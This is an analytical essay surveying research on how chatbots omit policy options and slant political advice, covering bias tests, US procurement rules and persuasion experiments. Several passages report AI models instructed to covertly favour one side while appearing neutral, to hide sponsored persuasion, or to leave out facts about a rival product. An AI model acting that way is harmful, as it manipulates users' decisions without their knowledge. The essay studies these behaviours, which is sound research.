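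Anthropic concedes much of this, accepting that there is no agreed definition of political bias, that different measures might give quite different results, and that its test covers mainly US politics and only one reply at a time. It defends its three measures as a compromise, arguing that almost no model would pass if it kept adding requirements. That is a fair reply to demands for perfect symmetry, but it doesn't address the criticism about missing options, which would require a different test.

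Both companies have also sought outside opinions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people about the Model Spec and made some changes where they disagreed with it. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says the company has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. In April 2026 Anthropic was working with three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation, on a broader review of how its models handle freedom of expression. People with unusual politics are well placed to notice a missing option, so these exercises may do more to reveal omissions than the automated scores, if someone asks those people what was left out.

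### What the US government requires

The scores now also matter to the companies because they sell to the government. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. That December, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the principles.

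OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out two principles for AI models. The first, truth-seeking, requires that when a user wants facts or analysis, a model be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

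The exception for visible judgments makes sense because a slant that the user can see isn't stealthy. But neither principle mentions options. A developer who deliberately trained a model to leave out policies the developer disliked would probably break the neutrality rule, but probably not if the model left them out because of patterns in its training text, since nobody intended the omission. An agency could try to argue that an incomplete list isn't objective, though every fact in it might be true.

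According to Government Executive (2025), the guidance also prompts agencies to review existing contracts and modify any that don't comply, and it gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules. In a purchasing document that May, the Department of Energy (2026) said agencies must enforce the two principles when they buy language models. National security systems are exempt, though *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* notes that OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them anyway.

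Agencies rely largely on what the seller provides to check compliance. They can request documents such as model cards, which summarise a model's training, known risks and test scores, according to a law firm's summary, *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors*. A vendor could offer a high even-handedness score as evidence of neutrality. An official who plans to use the model to draft option papers would learn more by asking it for options on a few past decisions and comparing its lists with the options the agency considered.

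## What chatbots leave out when they set out policy choices

Few if any researchers have published a comparison of a chatbot's list of policy options with somebody else's, though officials would find that comparison the most useful. In 2026 several groups tested what chatbots include, leave out or put first when they write about politics, but most of them measured viewpoints rather than policy options.

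### Training a model to treat two sides alike

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what they call covert political bias, in which a chatbot states no opinion of its own but handles comparable left-wing and right-wing subjects differently. Their paper, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, lists 38 techniques of covert bias and sorts them into seven categories. Phan and Kim work at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

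The category closest to omission is "information selection", which covers bias in what an answer includes, excludes or prioritises. Its five techniques are presenting only the facts that support one story, leaving out the background a reader needs to understand an event, dwelling on one side's successes or the other's failures, presenting an opponent's most extreme members as typical, and giving some groups' grievances more attention than others'. All five concern information about a subject, so a chatbot that described rent control fairly but never mentioned building more homes would probably use none of them.

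Phan and colleagues measured the bias with a paired-prompt test that used 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in five different wordings, which made 1,000 pairs of requests. GPT-5.5 graded each pair of answers for differences in rhetoric and framing, using the 38 techniques as a guide, and graded each answer separately for helpfulness. They needed both scores because a model can be even-handed but useless if it hedges about everything, or helpful but slanted if it argues whatever the user wants.

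They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad something was, and the model earned a reward for answering directly. The other half were open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Phan and colleagues had another model write two reference answers, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. A grader placed Qwen's answer on a scale between them, and the reward was

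reward = points for balance × points for helpfulness.

An answer at the midpoint earned 4 points for balance, and a fully helpful one earned 3 for helpfulness. The two scores were multiplied, so the highest possible reward was 12. A balanced but noncommittal answer earned only 4, less than the 6 for a helpful answer with a mild slant.

The training raised Qwen's score for consistent framing from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. The best of the other models in the main comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. The percentages are averages of grades on a three-point scale, so 61.5 percent isn't the share of pairs without bias. Three other graders gave the trained model between 45 and 60 percent for framing, and its average across the two scores was the highest under every grader.

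These are big improvements, but it's unclear how much of the change came from leaving less out, because Phan and colleagues report no separate score for information selection. Like Anthropic's test, their method can miss an omission that both sides share. If neither reference answer on housing mentions a land tax, an answer midway between them can leave it out and still earn all 12 points. Phan and colleagues warn that lopsided reference answers would teach a model a skewed idea of balance, but two answers that omit the same option wouldn't look lopsided.

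### Dividing a social budget

Looking for left or right bias may also miss what chatbots leave out. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among twelve areas. Each model did this six times for Spain and six times for Germany. The instructions told the model that it was a public policy expert, and gave the size of the budget and a short description of the country's problems.

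All four models gave much less to pensions than European governments do, and much more to housing and employment. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán argue that this pattern doesn't follow the left-right divide, because a left-leaning model might be expected to favour pensions. It doesn't follow nationality either, since the two most similar models were the American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek. The researchers conclude that the models favour whatever people debate most in public. Newspapers discuss the housing crisis constantly, and pensions much less.

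This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the distortion. The models had to fund areas such as education, justice and the environment, which have no share in the reference figures. About 41 percent of the models' money went to the seven areas missing from the table below, so the five areas in the table were bound to look underfunded. The last two columns correct for this by counting only the money that went to those five.

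| Area | Models' average | Approximate actual share | Models, five areas only | Actual, five areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 15% | 40–45% | 25% | 49% |
| Health | 19% | 25–30% | 31% | 32% |
| Family | 6% | 8–10% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 11% | 5–6% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 9% | 1–3% | 15% | 2% |

The shortfalls in health and family spending disappear, and pensions get about half their actual share instead of a third of it. The extra money for housing and employment stands out even more.

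The number of areas on the list may also have influenced the result. An even split among twelve areas would give each 8.3 percent, and GPT-4o gave pensions about 8 percent in both countries, so it may simply have been dividing the money roughly evenly. A researcher could test this by merging some of the other areas and seeing whether the share for pensions rises.

Current spending isn't necessarily right, and someone designing a budget from scratch could sensibly want more for housing. But a finance minister can't halve pensions next year, because people have already earned them, and an adviser that overlooks this gives bad advice whatever its politics. The researchers supplied the list of spending areas, so the models couldn't omit one, and the study is evidence about their priorities rather than about missing options.

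### Writing help before the Swedish election

People ask chatbots to write something more often than to divide a budget. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 107 proposals connected with Sweden's September 2026 election, most of them from online voting guides. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a policy brief or a tweet, and wrote each request in three versions, one calling the proposal a good idea, one calling it a bad idea and one doing neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the resulting answers, about 148,000 in all, by whether they supported the proposal, opposed it or balanced both sides.

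One of the categories directly measures omission, because it contains answers that give arguments for a proposal and none against it. The table counts the proposals for which at least half of a model's answers to the neutral version fell into a single category.

| Model | Mostly one-sided support | Mostly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 |
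| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 |

No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, which included leaving the EU, leaving NATO and allowing nuclear weapons on Swedish soil. This looks more like a tendency to go along with the request than like ideology. On average, the models other than Grok leaned towards both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which are roughly opposite policies.

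The researchers' own requests caused some of this one-sidedness. One of their "neutral" requests was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a writer who gives only supporting arguments has done what was asked. Manifestos and press releases are normally one-sided too. Bruinsma and colleagues haven't yet separated the results by type of text or finished checking the automatic sorting against human judgments. But all six models got the same requests, so the difference between models, from 2 proposals to 50, still shows that one-sided answers were avoidable.

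The balanced answers may also leave out options, such as keeping Sweden's own currency but tying its value to the euro, as Denmark does.

### Does an answer cover the reasonable views?

Other tests measure how many of the reasonable views on a question an answer includes, rather than comparing two sides. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. A view counts as reasonable if there is some but not conclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

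Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this into a score:

coverage = number of reasonable views the answer represents / number of reasonable views.

For example, they found six views on a question about gun control. If an answer represents only the wish for stricter laws (held by about 61 percent of participants) and a mixed position (about 5 percent), its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each view by its share of supporters raises the score to 0.66. Leaving out rare opinions lowers an answer's weighted score less, so that score is less useful for finding neglected views.

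To find the views, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own opinion, voted on other people's opinions, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group people who thought alike. An answer counted as covering a group's view if the group rated it at least 4 on average.

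The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. They scored lower, between 0.22 and 0.36, on the 15 most political questions. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score to only 0.69, so consulting several chatbots helps but still leaves out a good deal.

These scores probably overstate how much the answers omit. A gun owner may give a 3 to an answer that mentions their view in one of its six sentences, and the test then counts that view as missing. The groups were also small. About 60 people answered each question, and the political questions had 9.6 groups on average, so groups averaged about six people and one or two harsh raters could change the result.

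*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to include more viewpoints, uses a looser standard. Its automated grader checks whether an answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view, not whether the whole answer represents that person. This comes closer to measuring omission, but it means the new scores cannot be compared with the old ones.

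Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with an earlier study of which answers people found politically slanted. Models that people judged more neutral tended to cover fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41, but a correlation of that size among only seven models could easily arise by chance. If the pattern is real, it is important, because a bland centrist answer can look neutral by leaving most opinions out.

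In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) broke the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and checked how many of those claims a chatbot's answer included. Models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. Reddit users are not typical of the public, as one reviewer objected, but this matters less when comparing two answers to the same question.

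*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews written by people with reviews written by models. The models were much better at covering the topics people raised than at covering people's perspectives. If the same is true of policy, a chatbot's briefing could discuss land use and still leave out the land-use reform that the reader would prefer.

Automated graders may have trouble with all of this. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests whether models can count the distinct opinions in a text, match opinions and identify which side an opinion supports. People beat every model by a clear margin on each task. The models it names, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so current graders may do better. Still, anyone who uses a model to look for missing views should first check that it can recognise the views that are present.

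### Counting options: an invented example

None of these tests counts the policy options that chatbots present. The budget study supplied the list of options, the Swedish study supplied one proposal at a time, and the pluralism tests count opinions.

Suppose a city asks a chatbot how to lower rents, and a researcher has compiled a reference list from the published proposals of two parties and some housing experts.

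| Option | Proposed by | In the chatbot's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap yearly rent increases | Left-wing party | Yes |
| Build city-owned housing | Left-wing party | Yes |
| Restrict short holiday lets | Left-wing party | No |
| Allow taller buildings | Right-wing party | Yes |
| Speed up building permits | Right-wing party | Yes |
| Sell unused city land to builders | Right-wing party | No |
| Tax homes left empty | Experts | No |
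| Tax land more and buildings less | Experts | No |
| Allow flats in basements and garages | Experts | No |
| Help owners turn offices into flats | Experts | No |

The answer names two options from each party, and a paired-prompt test would have no reason to object. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends checking coverage together with what it calls validity, the share of an answer's views that appear on the reference list. Applied to options, the scores are:

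coverage = 4/10 = 40%

validity = 4/4 = 100%.

Every proposal in the answer is real, but six others are missing. One of these is restricting holiday lets, which might be the city's best choice if it has no money and needs results within a year.

The answer also omits the option of leaving the policy unchanged. The reference list omits it too, because parties and experts seldom publish a plan to do nothing. American environmental law avoids this problem by requiring every list of options to include "no action". Waiting could be a good option if thousands of new homes will be finished next year anyway. Adding "no action" to the reference list lowers the answer's coverage to 4/11, or 36 percent.

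Other choices about the list change the score by more than that, even though the chatbot's answer stays the same. Using only the parties' proposals raises coverage to 4/6, or 67 percent. If national law bars the city from taxing land or empty homes, those two options shouldn't count, and coverage is 4/8, or 50 percent. Combining taller buildings and faster permits into one option, "make building easier", gives 3/9, or 33 percent.

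Whoever compiles the reference list therefore has some of the power that the test is supposed to check. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes the same point about viewpoints, arguing that it matters who proposed them, who judged them relevant, and what happened when the judges disagreed. One remedy it describes is to let the reference list vary between groups of people. For the rent question, a researcher could ask tenants, landlords and city officials for separate lists and report the coverage of each. A single average would hide the gap if an answer covered 80 percent of the landlords' list but only 20 percent of the tenants'.

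Coverage also doesn't measure how a chatbot ranks the options. A chatbot that named all ten would score 100 percent even if it spent three paragraphs on rent caps and gave holiday lets half a sentence at the end.

### Why chatbots leave things out

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the user's wording. In the Swedish study, when the request called a proposal a bad idea, 97 to 99 percent of each model's answers opposed it. When the request called it a good idea, 83 to 93 percent supported it. Mundada and colleagues found that chatbots present fewer views even when a user only reveals a belief. So an official who asks a chatbot to "explain why we should cap rents" will probably get a narrower answer than one who asks what the city could do about rents.

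The wording of the prompts may also explain part of the budget study's results. The Spanish prompt mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment, and the German one mentioned housing shortages in large cities. The wording can't explain everything, because both prompts also mentioned an ageing population, which should have helped pensions.

Instructions from the operator, the business that deploys the model, can also change an answer. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. The instructions raised the score for consistent framing from 39.3 to 50.8 percent but lowered the score for helpfulness from 64.3 to 52.4 percent.

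Phan and colleagues' slanted reference answers are more worrying evidence. To get them, they told a model that it was secretly a left-wing or right-wing activist who had to appear neutral and make no false claims, which is an instruction to commit stealth issue advocacy. When they tried this on four models, an automated grader found strong differences between the left-wing and right-wing versions on at least 94 percent of topics for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, but on only 12 percent for GPT-5.5. An operator could therefore get a covertly partisan assistant with a short paragraph of instructions. The experiment doesn't show that any operator has done this, or how much of the slant came from omission.

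The evidence on training with human or model ratings is mixed. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that this training makes a model's answers more alike, but largely because each answer becomes longer and includes information that the model would previously have spread across several answers. Someone who asks only once therefore gets an answer that leaves out less.

Ratings could also teach a model to leave alternatives out. The helpfulness grader that Phan and colleagues used for their test gives zero to an answer that lays out pros and cons when the user asked for an argument. That is reasonable for such requests, but a model trained on similar ratings might stop volunteering alternatives in general. Their own training didn't make Qwen volunteer opposing views less often. On Anthropic's paired-prompt test, Qwen volunteered them in 39 percent of answers before training and 43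 percent after, but nobody counted how many options it offered before and after.

The evidence about the training text is much weaker. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán infer from the budgets that the models absorbed the priorities of public debate, but they didn't examine any training text or measure how often it mentions housing or pensions. They suggest repeating the experiment with actual spending figures in the prompt. If the models then gave pensions a realistic share, they had probably lacked those figures before. Otherwise, the preference would be harder to remove.

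Pressure to be brief is the most obvious cause of these omissions, and hardly anyone has tested it. A chatbot can't explain ten policies in 100 words, and a reader may not want ten. The coverage score in the rent example doesn't account for length, since it rises with each listed option the answer names, however long the answer becomes. But a chatbot could name the six missing rent policies in one sentence if it didn't explain them. A researcher could measure the effect of brevity by asking the rent question with limits of 50, 200 and 1,000 words and counting how many of the ten options appear each time.

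## Experiments on whether a slanted AI adviser changes decisions

A chatbot's omissions matter only if they change what people decide. Researchers have mostly tested the related question of whether a chatbot that secretly favours one side can sway its users. The two most relevant experiments seem to disagree. In one, eight weeks of covert argument barely changed anyone's mind. In the other, a short chat with a biased model led people to move about 8 percent of an imaginary city's budget.

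### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group got a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second got an ordinary chatbot. The third also got an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

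The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison would have a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations. The true covert effect could then be zero or as high as 0.12, which is still only a third of the open one. (Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow the margin.)

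The average presumably includes people who never mentioned the policy. If only a tenth of participants mentioned it, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the effect on that tenth would be 0.034 / 0.10 = 0.34 standard deviations, almost as large as the open conversation's effect. If everyone mentioned it, covert argument was about a tenth as powerful as open argument. The first case would be much more worrying for an official who asks a chatbot for policy options, because the topic always comes up in that conversation.

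Timing probably also explains some of the gap, since the open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks and the covert arguments could come at any point. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation had faded at that rate, it would still have been about 0.14, four times the covert effect.

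A chatbot has to persuade less forcefully if it wants to hide its purpose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book to keep from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When a chatbot only placed sponsored books first, 26.8 percent of people picked one. When it argued for them, 61.2 percent did, and when it argued while concealing its intent, 40.7 percent did. Concealment removed about 60 percent of the increase from arguing, but the remaining increase of about 14 percentage points was still large.

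Neither fading nor concealment seems enough to explain a tenfold gap, and the most likely main reason is that the policy seldom came up. Velez and colleagues similarly argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to have openly persuasive conversations, which chatbots can't force people into. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that there is no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies. That is reassuring about open campaigns, but a covert slant is the kind of persuasion outsiders would be least likely to notice.

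### A biased adviser on the city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats discuss political choices with GPT-3.5-turbo. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral, and nobody told the participants that it might be biased.

In the budget task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They made a first allocation, sent it to the model for feedback, exchanged at least three messages with it and submitted a final version. Participants changed their allocations most when the model leaned the opposite way from their own party. The table gives the average change as a share of the budget, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

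| Spending area | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

In both groups, spending on education and welfare together changed by 8.4 percent of the budget between the first allocation and the last, in the direction the model favoured. Some of the changes are less certain when compared with those people made after talking to the neutral model. For Democrats who talked to the conservative model, the differences from the neutral model's group were clear in education and veterans' spending, but those in safety and welfare could have been due to chance.

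Participants also gave their opinions on obscure topics before and after asking the model about them. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats became more favourable to conservative causes such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved people of both parties in a liberal direction. A model used as a neutral baseline can evidently be slanted too.

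Fisher and colleagues' participants didn't know about the bias either, so covertness alone can't explain why Velez and colleagues found so little effect. One difference is that everyone in Fisher and colleagues' budget task discussed the decision with the model just before making it, and 48 percent asked for its opinion. That is much closer to how an official would consult an adviser. But the sample was small, the model is now old, and it's easy to follow advice about a hypothetical budget.

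### Does it help to notice?

Fifty-four percent of the people who talked to a biased model recognised that it was biased, but their answers moved about as much as everyone else's. Fisher and colleagues caution that the experiment may have been too small to detect a protective effect. People who said they knew more than average about AI were somewhat less affected, but only on a few measures, and they may also have differed in other ways. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gives a more hopeful finding in its title.

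Warnings have had mixed results. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28 percent, and people argued back more. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. In the book experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share choosing sponsored books from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people discount an adviser they think is hostile to them more than one that merely has a goal.

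These warnings told people to distrust what the chatbot wrote. Someone who distrusts an argument can ask for evidence or look for the other side's case, but neither will necessarily reveal an option the chatbot left out.

### Slanted argument and a shortened list

An adviser can steer a decision by arguing for one of the options it presents or by leaving an option out. For example, an official might ask a chatbot how to lower rents. If the chatbot lists rent caps, faster building permits and limits on holiday lets, then argues hard for caps, she can question its claims about caps. If it describes caps and permits fairly but never mentions limits on holiday lets, she may check every claim and find nothing wrong.

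Neither experiment tested the second situation. Fisher and colleagues gave everyone the same four spending areas, so the model could only make some seem more important than others. It did this mainly through framing, such as emphasizing safety or fairness. The participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment already had a view on the policy, so they knew it existed.

An omission could have more effect than an argument, because people don't defend an option they have never considered. It could also have less, because it affects only people who would have chosen the missing option and don't think of it themselves. Let *s* be the share of people who would choose an option if it were listed, and *r* the share of those people who would come up with it anyway. Leaving it out then lowers its support by

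*s* × (1 − *r*).

With *s* at 20 percent and *r* at 25 percent, the option loses 15 percentage points. An option that only 2 percent would choose can't lose more than 2 points, and a famous one loses little because *r* is close to 1. Omission therefore takes the most support from options that people would like if they saw them but rarely think of.

The two kinds of steering can produce the same recommendation. An adviser who recommends caps may prefer them to limits on holiday lets, or may never have considered the limits. *Choice via AI* (2026) formally models an AI adviser that can overlook options on a menu or recommend something that isn't on it. It gives a condition under which misreading the menu could explain all of the adviser's mistakes, with no inconsistency in its choices. Repeated odd recommendations are therefore weak evidence of a political preference unless someone also checks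 what the adviser took the options to be.

### The closest experiments

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that removes a policy option from an AI's list and measures what people then choose. Decoy experiments add an option to the list instead.

The closest experiment with human participants found that a shorter list of options helped. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a wildfire-fighting game in which they chose which burning tile to deal with next. An AI scored every available move from 0 to 1 and let players choose only among moves that scored close to the best one. The researchers could adjust how close a move had to be, from leaving players almost no choice to letting them pick any burning tile. Players with the AI's help did about 30 percent better than people playing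 alone and slightly better than the AI alone.

This is a good argument for screening rules when everyone agrees on the goal, as players of a game with a score do. The game also showed blocked tiles as faded, so the players knew which moves the AI had ruled out.

Other researchers have tested hidden omissions on simulated people. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a shopping assistant was told to leave out an important attribute of a rival product, and the omission left simulated buyers worse off. A milder commercial incentive had no effect. The buyers' preferences were invented, so the size of the loss can't be used to estimate the effect on real shoppers.

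*Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines chatbots that drop critical information because they have stored a user's preference for short answers. A second AI model read the answers as if it were a non-expert and made a plan. Its plans were harmful 20 percent of the time without the stored preference and 23 percent of the time under one version of it, with no clear difference under the others. But the reader was a capable model that could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, which means its *r* was high. A person who asks a chatbot for help probably has a lower *r*, and the researchers call human readers "the open question".

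### A direct test

A direct test would keep the facts and tone the same and change only which options the AI presents. Participants could ask an AI how a city should lower rents. The AI would offer up to five options, each described in a prewritten paragraph of the same length and style, without comparing them. Researchers would randomly assign participants to six groups. One group would see all five options, and the other five groups would each see four, with a different option missing. To keep the answers equally long, the AI would replace the missing paragraph with background about the city.

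Participants should give their final answer by writing what they think the city should do. A form with all five options would reveal the missing one, and a form with only four would prevent them from choosing it, as on an Oregon school ballot. Assistants who don't know which list each person saw should then sort the answers.

Participants should also be free to question the AI. If someone asks what else the city could do, the AI should name the missing option and describe it as fully as the others. The share of participants who ask would show how much users' curiosity protects them.

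To measure awareness, the researchers would then ask whether the list seemed complete and what, if anything, was missing. Finally, they would show everyone all five options and let them choose again. Salvi and colleagues similarly revealed which books were sponsored and asked again whether people wanted to keep their book or take a dollar. In the groups where the chatbot had argued for sponsored books, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. In the rent experiment, people who had seen the full list from the start should also choose again, because some people change their minds just because they are asked a second time.

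If omission lowered an option's support from 20 percent to 5 percent, a study would need about 75 people per group, or 450 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a drop from 20 to 15 percent would take about 900 people per group. Researchers could also run every version a second time with the AI arguing for one of the listed options, to measure the effects of slanted argument and omission on the same scale.

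The results should also show which options people choose in place of the hidden one. An adviser who wants rent caps gains from hiding the limits on holiday lets only if people who would have chosen the limits choose caps instead. If most of them choose faster permits, the omission has changed the decision without helping the adviser's cause.

Asking the same people again a month later would show how long the effect lasts. Arguments tend to lose their effect over time, and an omission might too if people come across the missing option in the news. Otherwise, nothing would prompt them to reconsider.

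## What the cases share, and whether a neutral list is possible

Few of the advisers in these cases seem to have meant to mislead anyone. The table compares nine lists and how each became narrow.

| Case | Who set the list | What was missing | Screening rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon school budgets, 1970s | School boards | A smaller budget | None; each board proposed one figure |
| Hubble panel, 2004 | The panel, within its assignment | Letting Hubble fail and funding other science | The option had to extend the telescope's life |
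| Afghanistan review, 2009 | The Pentagon | A plan for 20,000 troops, until Obama ordered it | What the commanders thought would succeed |
| British modelling, early March 2020 | Modellers, and officials who sent questions | Detailed estimates for lockdown | What politicians seemed likely to accept |
| Marion reservoir | Army Corps of Engineers | A separate water source for each customer | One source had to supply both |
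| Toledo airport | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Serious study of staying in Fort Wayne | The hub had to be near Toledo |
| Montgomery's childbirth | Her doctor | The risk that made a caesarean worth considering | The doctor's view that caesareans were not in women's interests |
| McCulloch's heart treatment | His cardiologist | Anti-inflammatory drugs | What the cardiologist considered reasonable |
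| Dutch voting advice, 2025 | Four chatbots | Four parties that almost never came first | Unknown |

The same cases also differ in what the advisers claimed and in how anyone found the gap.

| Case | Did the adviser claim neutrality? | Did anyone show intent to steer? | How the gap came to light | Could the decision maker look elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | No | The boards were open about it | Voters knew from the start | No |
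| Hubble | Yes | No | The panel printed its instructions | Yes, and Congress did |
| Afghanistan | On some points | Yes, for the 20,000-troop plan | Biden and Mullen's deputy pressed for the plan | Only the Pentagon could draft troop plans |
| British modelling | Yes | No | Advisers told journalists, then a public inquiry | Yes, to China's example |
| Marion | Implicitly | No | Landowners knew of a pipeline | Yes |
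| Toledo | Implicitly | No | The FAA named Fort Wayne in its report | Yes |
| Montgomery | Implicitly | Yes | A lawsuit after the birth | Yes, had she known to ask |
| McCulloch | Implicitly | No | A lawsuit after his death | Yes, had he known to ask |
| Dutch chatbots | Implicitly | No | A regulator tested them with invented voters | Yes, to online voting guides |

Proof of intent is rare, though it exists for Montgomery's doctor and Admiral Mullen. A definition of stealth issue advocacy that requires intent would miss all the other cases except Oregon, where the boards hid nothing.

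Most of the screening rules became known only afterwards. Judges had to infer the purposes behind the Marion and Toledo projects, and Edmunds explained the modellers' guess to the Inquiry three years later. The Hubble panel is the exception because it printed its instructions with its report.

People who noticed that an option was missing usually knew about it already. Cartwright had written the plan that Mullen held back, and the Dutch regulator had two voting guides to compare with the chatbots. Poliseli (2026), in *Philosophy of Scientific Advice to Policymakers*, argues that good advice needs the practical knowledge of citizens as well as formal science. Marion's landowners, for example, knew about the pipeline from Rend Lake. Oregon's voters also had practical knowledge but had no way to use it.

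However, all nine are cases that somebody noticed. If people mostly find gaps because they already know the missing option, these tables will also lack options that no outsider has thought of. Such omissions could be common, and it's hard to see how anyone would count them.

### Why every list needs a screening rule

In Pielke's restaurant story, the honest broker can describe every restaurant because a town has a limited number of them. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, doubts that this works for policy. Most problems have so many possible responses that advisers must decide which ones are feasible, and judgments of feasibility often include value judgments. An adviser who rules out a new technology as too expensive has decided roughly how much the result is worth.

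Roussos's example is SAGE, whose minutes from February 2020 describe restrictions on international travel and on movement within Britain as "draconian". The committee set them aside at that stage. The word combines a prediction that people in Britain wouldn't put up with such measures and a judgment that a democracy shouldn't impose them. Evidence could have tested the prediction, though epidemiologists weren't the obvious people to gather it, and the judgment was for ministers to make. He suspects that the scientists reacted emotionally to what China had done, and calls this "subconscious Issue Advocacy".

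That is a guess about their feelings. Edmunds's explanation, that modellers weren't sure what politicians would accept, accounts for much the same omission without assuming that they disliked lockdowns. But the argument doesn't depend on the guess, because a rule of leaving out what people won't accept carries a value judgment whatever the adviser's reason for using it.

Advisers also choose which consequences to list for each option. Roussos imagines water scientists who warn that a flood threatens a village. If they describe the problem only as harm to the village, diverting the water onto farmland looks almost harmless, because they have left out the damage to crops and livestock. The farmers would lose out even if the list of options were complete.

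A screening rule can be built into a computer model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, tries to inform policy without prescribing it. New Economic Thinking's *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking* presents research arguing that this caution has turned into a prescription. Nearly all the models used for the panel's scenarios assume that a single global carbon price is the efficient policy and that any departure from it lowers welfare. The models therefore put other policies at a disadvantage without anyone on the panel having to justify it.

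### Pamuk's paradox

In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that governments expect advice from scientific committees to be both neutral and useful, and that they can't fully have both. Advice is neutral if the advisers refrain from moral and political judgments, and useful if it helps the government set goals and reach them.

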